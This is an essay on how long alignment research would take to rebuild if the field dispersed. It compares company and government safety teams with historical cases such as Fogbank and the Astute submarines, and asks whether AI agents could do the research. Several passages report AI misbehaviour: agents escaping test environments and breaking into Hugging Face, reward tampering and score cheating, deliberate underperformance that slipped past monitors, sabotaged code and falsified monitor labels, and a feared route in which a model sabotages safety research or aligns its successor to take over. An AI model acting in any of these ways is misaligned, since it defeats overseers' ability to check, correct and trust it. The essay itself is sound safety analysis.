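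Senior people took longest to find. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that the taskforce's hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government when companies offered high pay and prestige. Some early leaders were only on loan. Yarin Gal kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy after six months. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a Google DeepMind team working on aligning superhuman AI, joined about seven months after recruitment began. Hogarth wrote these reports partly to attract more recruits, so he probably emphasised what went well.

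### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A team inside an AI company can start faster because the company already has models, computers and staff. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team's first members came from the previous alignment team and elsewhere in the company.

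The OpenAI team published its first paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, on 14 December 2023, just over five months later. The researchers used a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to supervise GPT-4, which then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. A new team would probably need longer than five months, since some members of this one had already worked together on alignment.

The team had its staff, but most of the promised computing power never arrived. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between reviews. Nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant either 20% or 5% in each of the four years. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, put the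 real share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. An experiment that takes a month on a 5% share would take two and a half to five months on 1–2%, and longer on old chips.

Kahn's sources also said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the team's two leaders, was the only member with enough standing to argue for its share of the chips. He stopped working at the company after a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the sources thought the chip shortage then got worse, though one said it had been there from the start.

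Sutskever and the other leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. It told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit*, 2024). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was to lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo (2024).

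By late August Schulman had left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI until that April, said that only about 16 of some 30 people working there on the safety of human-level AI remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought those leaving were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. Some who left kept working in the field, as Kokotajlo did in his later forecasting work, and some who stayed moved to teams where they could do similar work. Still, OpenAI lost nearly half of this group within months, while worry about AI risk was high.

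The later arrangements were less stable than a single replacement team. In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of benefiting humanity, which is a different job from technical alignment research. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. According to Chen (2026), *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, the head of safety was leaving in July 2026 and an executive was to run research and safety together.

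Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation when those models broke out of their test environments. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how much work such changes interrupt, which is another reason not to judge a surviving company team by its headcount.

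### Moving people a company already employs

Anthropic made the fastest documented large-scale reassignment. In early April 2026 its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, two to three months later. The number of engineers moved equals a quarter of McAleese's 2025 estimate for the whole technical AI safety field.

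Anthropic's work is only a loose guide to how fast a company could rebuild alignment research, because most of it was security engineering directed by experts Anthropic already employed. Engineers cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters and retired old shared services. Security specialists already knew these remedies and could tell when a team had finished. After a reversal, alignment researchers might not know the remedy, in which case nobody could write criteria for when the work was finished.

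Anthropic later admitted that the experts had also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the incidents of 2026 took place. The extra engineers could not make up for this because they were working on problems the experts had already identified.

A small group can also respond quickly if it already exists. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August 2026, about five weeks after OpenAI traced the breach to its own models. Both already had staff who studied this kind of behaviour.

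| Case | Start | What already existed | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | June 2023 | Government backing, experienced people to hire elsewhere | First published technical results, May 2024 | 11 months |
| Superalignment | July 2023 | An alignment team, models and some chips | First paper, December 2023 | 5 months |
| Anthropic's reassignment | April 2026 | Staff, systems and security experts | Most teams meet their exit criteria, early summer | 2–3 months |
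| METR and Redwood Research | July 2026 | Two working research groups | Published investigation, August 2026 | About 5 weeks |

### What an experiment needs besides people

An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 gives an idea of the equipment involved. Researchers further trained a Claude Opus-class model on 80 real training environments, the tasks and scoring software developers use in reinforcement learning. Models had cheated in some of these environments during earlier training, and reviewers had found others easy to cheat. The resulting model broke out of simulated test environments, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. The researchers ran the same security simulations on the model before this training and on several public models, and none behaved as badly.

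For this, Anthropic needed a powerful model it could retrain, the chips to do it, other models to compare against, and the 80 flawed environments, which it had only because monitors and reviewers had flagged them earlier. Some of the simulations drew on an incident that the UK institute reported on 4 August, and Anthropic published its results on 31 August, so it was able to add a new type of failure to its tests in about four weeks. A new outside group would have had only the public models.

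Outside groups get access to unreleased models only if the companies agree. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the UK taskforce access by the time it was 11 weeks old. But in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, which had not happened before with a major model. TNW, which covered the report in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, had not verified it, and Anthropic had not explained it. Companies can also be generous, as when Anthropic gave METR access to its internal systems that autumn. A rebuilt group would have to negotiate access with companies that might not welcome what it found.

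Chips are a problem mainly for small groups. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) to investigate the Hugging Face breach, with AI agents scanning its records. The investigation had lasted little more than two weeks, so this equals 7,000 to 8,000 chips running around the clock. Fortune (2026) put the cost at between $4 million and $15 million, with $7 million as a likely figure. At $300,000 per person, a nine-person nonprofit, the average size in McAleese's list, would spend $2.7 million a year, so it could not have paid for this investigation without a new grant.

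Anthropic took about a month to overhaul its training environments, even with the people who had built them on hand. In April 2026 it froze all changes to the environments it used to train its production models. One group rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and its scoring had to follow an agreed specification. The group also added protections against accidentally training on a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Meanwhile, the builders of each environment tested and repaired it, and it had to pass a new review before Anthropic would train on it. If the builders had left, their replacements would first have had to work out what each environment was meant to reward.

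Monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that check what a model does and flag problems. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic needed a modified version for reinforcement learning, because a model trained under a monitor may learn to evade it. Staff built that version during the pause in higher-risk training, and at the end of August some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an updated monitor. On 26 August, more than five weeks after tracing the breach, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run while it checked its new safeguards in smaller runs.

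A group with a new test suite has no past results to help it spot tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while attempting ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Someone who had compared past results might have noticed that these tasks were perhaps impossible and removed them.

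Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to confirm that each task can be solved. It also asks them to let the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision, and to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. These rules are sensible, but they add work before a new group can produce its first result.

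Later groups can reuse some of what earlier ones built. The UK AI Safety Institute released Inspect, its software for running safety tests, for anyone to use (*Fourth progress report*, 2024). A new group would not have to write that software again, but it would still have to design tests for the problem that had caused the reversal.

### What goes stale even in a standing field

Some of this equipment would need replacing even if nobody had left. Anthropic has been building tools to catch reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated in ways the company noticed only late in training. It has put considerable effort into changing the tools with each generation of models. It began with a few simple monitors and later used software to review every environment before and during training, but by spring 2026 that system could not keep up either.

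Secure test environments also become outdated. OpenAI had tested the environment its agents escaped from in July, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in it. Tests stop being useful when models can solve all of them or recognise them as tests. When researchers change a test, they must rerun older models on it for a fair comparison, so those models must still be available.

This slightly weakens the case for keeping the field together. If a new generation of models arrives every six months, a field that dispersed for two years would miss four generations, but a standing field would also have replaced most of its monitors and tests in that time. The greater loss would be the records of past failures and the people who know how to make the replacements. Anthropic could run its reward-hacking experiment quickly because it had kept a record of which environments models had cheated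 in. Keeping such records takes few resources, and a company could do it even if most of its alignment researchers left.

### Waiting for money

No published figures seem to show how long AI safety funders take to pay out after an alarm. The UK institute's 11 months exclude this wait because they start when its chair arrived, after the government had decided on the appointment. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's quarterly reviews. A team that just missed one would wait three months for the next, unless managers approved an exception. The Superalignment team waited much longer for its promised share and never got it, so a public promise of resources is weak evidence that they will arrive.

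Funders can also change how they spend money they have already set aside. The Superalignment team planned to offer more than $2 million in prizes. It later cancelled them and moved the money to a grants programme, according to a note on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk about the team's first paper.

After a full dispersal, funders would probably take longer to decide on grants. Many of the people who once judged alignment proposals would have moved to other subjects, and those who remained would have fewer trusted researchers to ask for advice. A funder could avoid most of the delay by reserving money and deciding in advance what evidence would justify spending it, but the money would go unspent for years while most people thought the problem was solved.

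### Which steps can run in parallel?

The UK taskforce arranged access to models and computers and signed up existing research groups as partners while it was hiring. But some steps have to wait for others. Researchers cannot run baselines without models and chips, and nobody should run a risky test before checking that its environment is sealed. The table gives invented durations for a new outside group, chosen so that the steps after funding roughly match the UK institute's 11 months.

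| Step | Months | Can begin after |
|---|---|---|
| Funder decides and pays | 3 | The decision to rebuild |
| Recruit leaders | 2 | Funding |
| Recruit researchers | 4 | Leaders arrive |
| Negotiate access to models | 3 | Leaders arrive |
| Secure chips | 3 | Leaders arrive |
| Build and check tests and monitors | 2 | Researchers, models and chips are in place |
| Run baselines and a first experiment | 3 | Tests and monitors are ready |

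These steps take 20 months if done one after another, or 14 if the group recruits researchers, negotiates access and secures chips at the same time. Cutting the negotiations from three months to one would then not shorten the total, because recruiting researchers takes four months. But if negotiations with a company took six months, the total would rise to 16. A company team that still had its people, models and chips would need only the last two steps, which take five months, as long as the Superalignment team took to produce its first paper.

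In this example the leaders arrive at the end of month 5. If each took on new fellows immediately, the fellows would finish a year's training at the end of month 17, just within the 18 months allowed for rebuilding in the invented timeline. The group's tests and monitors would not be ready until the end of month 11, so the fellows would spend the first six months without a working laboratory. If the funder took six months to pay instead of three, they would finish in month 20.

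## How long have other technical fields taken to rebuild?

The rebuild times discussed so far rest on hiring managers' impressions, a few organisations' records and some invented durations. Other technical fields have lost or neglected a capability and later needed it back. The cases below are famous because something went badly wrong or unusually well. They show how widely rebuild times can vary but not what is typical, since auditors rarely write about a capability that is rebuilt on time and without trouble.

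### A material nobody remembered how to make

Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76. Workers made it in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. The government later dismantled the production line and kept only a pilot plant that could make small test quantities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again.

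By then almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left, and few records of it existed, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. NNSA recognized the risk from the start and planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise on the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider a substitute material.

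The new plant was due to start in March 2005 but opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA also tightened the safety rules late in the project, which meant adding features such as earthquake-proof equipment. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons, and resumed only in 2004. NNSA had dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, even though it had warned in a review of an earlier refurbishment that assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" were often wrong.

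In March 2007 NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority across its laboratories and factories, in an effort called Code Blue, but still missed its September deadline for the first refurbished warhead by a year. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises an explanation from a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their product was purer than the original. They had evidently not known that the warhead needed the original impurity to work, and they had to change the process to put it back.

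NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulty of starting a complex plant from nothing, though it accepted that retirements had made this harder. The Center, a nonprofit, read the audit as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. This reading has some merit, because the plant's late opening matched the delay to the warheads almost exactly. But if the plant had opened on time, staff would still have had to discover the impurity problem, only a year earlier.

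The dates roughly separate the two causes. The plant opened around early 2006 and produced good material from spring 2008, so relearning the process took about two years, as NNSA had estimated. The earlier work at the pilot plant probably helped.

The audit also includes the cost of keeping a team together. Of the $69 million that the Fogbank problems cost, $24 million went to keeping the warhead assembly factory on standby for a year, including maintaining its technicians' skills.

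### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core that starts the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made up to 2,000 a year during the Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* (2015). Production stopped in 1989, after an FBI raid over safety and environmental violations. In December 1996 the Department of Energy chose Los Alamos as the place to resume production on a small scale.

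GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2008) reports that the Department of Energy aimed to make plutonium pits for the weapons stockpile by fiscal year 2001. Los Alamos certified the first one in 2007, more than ten years after the decision to make them. An NNSA press release (2007) called this "ahead of schedule", but it was ahead only of a schedule drawn up in 2000, not of the original goal.

Much more had survived than with Fogbank. Los Alamos had the country's only remaining complete plutonium manufacturing capability, in a research building from 1978. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of Rocky Flats notebooks, reports and welding procedures in a Denver vault. By 1995, weapons scientists were also compiling an archive of their know-how because they feared that their skills were fading (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Even so, the project needed more than 900 people,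 100 production processes and over 20 major pieces of equipment.

Los Alamos took six years to re-establish enough of the processes to make a certifiable plutonium pit. It qualified them in December 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Produces First Plutonium Pit Since 1989*, and made the first pit to stockpile standards in April 2003. Proving that the pit would work took another four years. The United States had stopped nuclear tests in 1992, so scientists could not explode warheads underground as earlier generations had, and relied on small experiments, old test data and computer models. Alignment researchers could have similar trouble proving that a remedy works on systems that are too dangerous to test freely, although that delay would be part of solution time.

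The rebuilt capability then went idle. Los Alamos made about 30 pits for the stockpile between 2007 and 2011, then stopped because the military needed no more of that type. In April 2026, *EnergySec* quoted the US energy secretary as saying that the laboratory had "just begun" production (Salem, 2026).

Large-scale pit production has never resumed. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1998) warned that the Department of Energy had done little to plan for making 150 to 500 pits a year, which it would need if a defect turned up throughout the stockpile. This resembles the problem of a reversal, because the extra capacity would matter only after a bad surprise. Medalia (2014), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production Options for Congress*, lists several attempts to build a larger plant, none of which were completed. For example, NNSA approved the need for one in 2002, but Congress cut its funding in the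 2006 budget, partly because it was unclear how many pits the country needed or how quickly the old ones aged.

The current plan, from 2018, calls for 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. NNSA authorised full construction of that plant's main building in October 2026, at a cost of $23.5 billion according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* gives September 2035 as the expected completion date, 46 years after Rocky Flats stopped making pits.

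The United States may have lost little by waiting to rebuild plutonium pit production. An expert review that NNSA summarised in August 2026 found that the existing pits were ageing slowly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. People who would let the alignment field disperse are hoping that waiting to rebuild it would also do little harm.

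### British submarine design

Britain's Vanguard submarines began entering service in 1993. Their designers had little comparable work until the government ordered the next class, Astute, in 1997. *Learning from Experience* (Schank et al., RAND, 2011) examines what went wrong with Astute. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had shed much of its experienced workforce, and its designers struggled with new computer-aided design software. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its own technical staff and passed more responsibility to the contractor, so fewer people in government could spot trouble early.

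In 2003 Britain's Astute submarine project brought in help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing submarines. The first Astute entered service in 2010, about five years late.

Astute took 13 years from contract to service, but the original schedule already allowed about eight. The five-year delay is a better measure of the gap's effect, though the new software and a poorly drawn contract caused some of it. Astute is the closest of the slow cases to alignment research because the shipyard had never closed, and much of what was lost was experience in design and supervision.

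### Coronavirus research between SARS and COVID-19

SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and the last known cases were in 2004. Interest in coronaviruses then declined. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher in Texas, told a US congressional committee in March 2020 that his team had made a SARS vaccine years earlier but could not find the money to test it in people. When COVID-19 appeared, no vaccine against any human coronavirus had been licensed.

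Some research had continued, helped by the appearance of MERS, a related disease, in 2012. By 2017 a group that included scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had found that two small changes to a coronavirus's spike protein would hold it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which produces a better immune response. When Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, the researchers could make the same changes to its spike almost at once. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine design enabled by prototype pathogen preparedness* (Corbett et al., 2020) describes this work. The first human trial of Moderna's vaccine began 66 days after the genome's release, and regulators authorised the first vaccines in December. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine used the same two changes.

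Governments and companies also spent enormous sums, and others had worked for years on the mRNA technology. Still, this case shows how much a small group can preserve if it keeps working on the right question, and it is the best historical argument that a partial dispersal of alignment research might be survivable. But the group was lucky that the new virus closely resembled those it had studied, whereas a reversal might come from a kind of failure that nobody had worked on.

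### The Manhattan Project

The American programme to build an atomic bomb is the usual example of rapid mobilisation. The US Army set up its organisation for the project in August 1942 and tested a bomb 35 months later, in July 1945. No industry for making bomb material had existed before the project. According to Hewlett and Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962), the project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, and its workforce peaked at well over 100,000.

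The Manhattan Project's scientists, however, were already trained. Physicists had been studying nuclear fission since its discovery in late 1938, and a British committee had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Many of the leading figures, such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, were refugees from Europe who had established their reputations years earlier. The project moved these people from universities and other war work, and hired younger scientists to work under them. Most of the money went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

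An emergency alignment programme could also borrow experienced people, because many thousands of machine-learning researchers already know the tools. They would know less about alignment than the physicists of 1942 knew about fission. The 35 months also include finding out how to make the bomb, so the equivalent in the invented timeline is rebuild time plus solution time, which comes to 30 months.

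### How fast do organisations forget?

Economists have tried to measure the loss of know-how directly, using factories whose output rose and fell. They usually treat experience as a stock that grows with production and shrinks with time:

experience this month = share retained × experience last month + new output.

Studies of forgetting in manufacturing estimate the monthly share of production experience retained that best explains how much labour each unit took. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War, and their estimates centred on about 75% a month. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found about 96% for Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. Thompson (2007) returned to the Liberty ships with better data in *How Much Did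 the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found a much slower loss than Argote and colleagues had, close to Benkard's.

| Study | Product | Experience lost per month | Left after 1 year without output | Left after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | About 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | About 4–6% | 48–61% | 23–38% |
| Benkard | Airliners | About 4% | 61% | 38% |

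Productivity falls by a smaller proportion than experience does. Suppose the labour needed per unit falls by 20% each time experience doubles, a common rule of thumb. At the rate of loss Benkard found, a year without output would raise the labour needed per unit by about 17%, and two years by about 37%. At the rate Argote and colleagues found, one year would triple it.

These studies measure repetitive manufacturing in organisations that were still running, so extending them to a complete stop is a guess, and extending them to research is a bigger guess. Argote and colleagues did not find that staff turnover explained the loss, while Benkard thought layoffs and the reshuffling of workers were an important part of it. If Benkard is right, rehiring the same people would recover some of the loss, which fits the earlier estimate that a former alignment researcher needs one to six months to resume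 work.

### Physical plant or people?

| Case | Capability lapsed | Decision to act | Output returned | What survived | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 1990 | 2000 | Spring 2008 | Pilot plant, few records | Building the plant |
| Pits, small scale | 1989 | December 1996 | 2007 | Research building, records, plutonium specialists | Re-establishing the processes |
| Pits, large scale | 1989 | 2002, then 2018 | Not yet | The same | Agreeing on a plant and building it |
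| Astute submarines | Early 1990s | 1997 | 2010 | Shipyard, some staff | Detailed design and construction |
| Coronavirus vaccines | Attention fell after 2004 | January 2020 | December 2020 | Small research groups, spike design | Large clinical trials |
| Manhattan Project | No earlier capability | August 1942 | July 1945 | Trained physicists | Producing uranium and plutonium |

Most of the longest delays involved specialized facilities or clinical trials, which alignment research largely lacks. It needs chips and access to models but has no equivalent of a plutonium building. In 2008, GAO found that Los Alamos could not increase pit production much because it was short of floor space and vault storage, and its chemistry building was in poor condition. Fogbank's plant took about six of the eight years, and clinical trials took up most of the time between the design of the coronavirus vaccines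 and their approval.

Delays caused by lost expertise were shorter, but still longer than the 18 months that the invented timeline allows for rebuilding. Relearning how to make Fogbank took about two years after the plant had opened. The loss of submarine designers contributed to a delay of five years. In the pit programme, delays from lost expertise and from missing equipment are hard to separate, because Los Alamos had to install equipment and work out processes at the same time. The coronavirus researchers, who had never stopped their work, were the only group to take less than 18 months.

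Alignment research may recover faster than the slow cases. Researchers publish much of their work and share code, whereas secrecy limited who could learn about Fogbank. They can also repeat many experiments in days. But companies keep some of their methods private, and published papers often leave out small practical details that cause trouble later, as Fogbank's impurity did.

The slow programmes also lacked urgency for most of their history. Congress could cancel a pit plant because the existing pits still worked, and might have acted differently if warheads had started to fail. A public alarm about AI would probably free money and staff much faster. But urgency did not quickly replace lost knowledge at Y-12. Code Blue had the attention of the country's weapons laboratories and production sites but still could not produce usable material in the six months before the deadline.

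## Could AI systems do the rebuilding?

Alignment research might not have to wait for people to relearn lost work, as the weapons plants did, because AI systems can already run many of its experiments. A new researcher takes a year or more to train and needs a mentor, but a company with one capable AI agent can run as many copies as its chips allow. If those copies can do the research, rebuild time is little more than the time it takes to start them.

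The cost would be modest. McAleese's 600 full-time researchers together work about 24,000 hours a week, which 143 agents could match by running day and night. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents cost about $22 an hour including chips, so those hours would cost around $530,000 a week. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a researcher's, but at that price a company could afford to waste many of them. In the invented timeline, cutting rebuild time from 18 months to one would let the dispersed field finish in 19 months, eight months before the point of no return. Agents might also shorten solution time.

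### Problems with a score

Models already help to develop their successors, and in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) the company asked whether they could help alignment researchers as much. The experiment behind that announcement is by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave agents the problem from the Superalignment team's first paper, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, which stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The main test was to judge which of two chat replies was better, and the score was the performance gap recovered:

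(student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score).

A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen the correct answers scores 1. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, sharing findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

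People gave each agent a different broad starting direction. Without these, the agents converged on a few approaches and progressed more slowly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, thought that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people had played.

The agents' methods did not all carry over to new settings. Of the two that Wen and colleagues tried on mathematics and coding problems, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. They also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The gain was within the noise, though they suspected that their own set-up was part of the reason. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out hidden answers by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which one raised the score.

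Agents have also reduced known safety failures. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that did this for problems such as political bias with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, went much further, covering ten failures that included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, testing training methods on small open models.

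Each failure had three to five public tests. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

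Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities, which suggests a single untested attempt is a weak baseline. The later version, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate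 Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the human ideas as "one-shot".

The check on general abilities was also loose, since it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The models became worse at following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and still passed. Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

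The agents relied heavily on the field's past work. Other agents first surveyed the published research for them. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed one published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. If the field dispersed, agents could still use its papers, but they would have much less to work with if the reversal exposed a failure that nobody had studied.

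### Open questions

Much alignment research has no agreed score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions of this kind. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave the central question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 and asked the paper's authors to grade the results as conference reviewers would. One paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was about a technical problem with models that analyse tables of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and rented chips.

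The authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both finished with more than half their credits unspent.

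Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, so the problem in this case was poor judgement rather than dishonesty.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Newer models may already do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. For now, agents seem much better able to replace the people who run experiments than those who decide which experiments are worth running.

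### Can people trust the research?

A reversal would be evidence that models are less trustworthy than people had thought, and the same models would be doing the research. This has arguably happened already. Wen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in April, before anyone knew that an early version of it had broken into real systems in January. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, which also took severely harmful actions when Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulation. Both cases show how little people may know about a model when they put it to work, though neither shows that the agents spoiled the research.

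Hubinger's main worry is that a misaligned model will sabotage safety research. He told Garriga-Alonso that such a model would not need to be able to take over the world itself, because it could align its successor to itself and leave the takeover to that successor. He thought some sabotage would be simple, such as reversing the sign of a result, and so might not show up in the model's written reasoning.

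There is some evidence that models can sabotage AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that models could deliberately underperform on machine-learning experiments without simple AI monitors noticing. In July 2026 it described models from several developers sabotaging code and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. It also found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which is relevant because the automated researchers work in teams. Anthropic's pre-release audits did catch a model trained to sabotage the company, but its sabotage was overt.

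*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even without sabotage, honest agents could produce convincing but wrong assurances of safety. Some research tasks, such as deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in the real world, have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. If agents were trained to satisfy human reviewers on these tasks, the mistakes that remained would mostly be ones reviewers tend to miss. In other sciences, later experiments usually expose an error, but a wrong assurance about a powerful model might lead to its release before anyone found the mistake.

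### Carlsmith's analysis

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between checking a piece of work and checking the process that produced it. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden, so the review is enough only if the manager also has reason to trust the employee. After a reversal, people would have less reason to trust the model and would need to rely more on checking its work.

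How well AI systems could do the rebuilding depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that aims to improve a number, such as a test score. He is fairly optimistic about experimental research, where experts can repeat a study or test its predictions. He worries most about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats and making the overall case that a model is safe. People have to act on this work before any experiment can settle whether it is right, so they can judge it only by thinking and arguing, which has often failed to produce agreement.

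| Task | How people can check it | What agents have done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce a known failure | Hidden tests | Beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Train a strong model with a weak teacher | Known answers | Recovered 0.97 of the gap on one dataset, no clear gain in production |
| Answer an open experimental question | Repeat the work, ask specialists | Specialists rejected both attempts |
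| Judge whether a new model is safe overall | Argument and judgement | None of these studies tested it |

Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first, then using it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, physicists who know little string theory could try to use an AI to reproduce recent string theory results that the AI had not seen. If they succeeded, people might be able to get reliable answers from an AI on questions they cannot judge alone. He doubts that building a trustworthy AI researcher requires major conceptual advances, though he does not rule it out.

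Models that secretly pursue their own goals make this harder, because they might do bad work on purpose or hold back good work. Checking can expose the first but not the second. Carlsmith sees three ways to proceed:

1. The models may turn out not to have such goals.
2. Researchers may be able to detect the goals and prevent them.
3. People may be able to get useful work from untrustworthy models by checking everything and closing off other ways to do harm.

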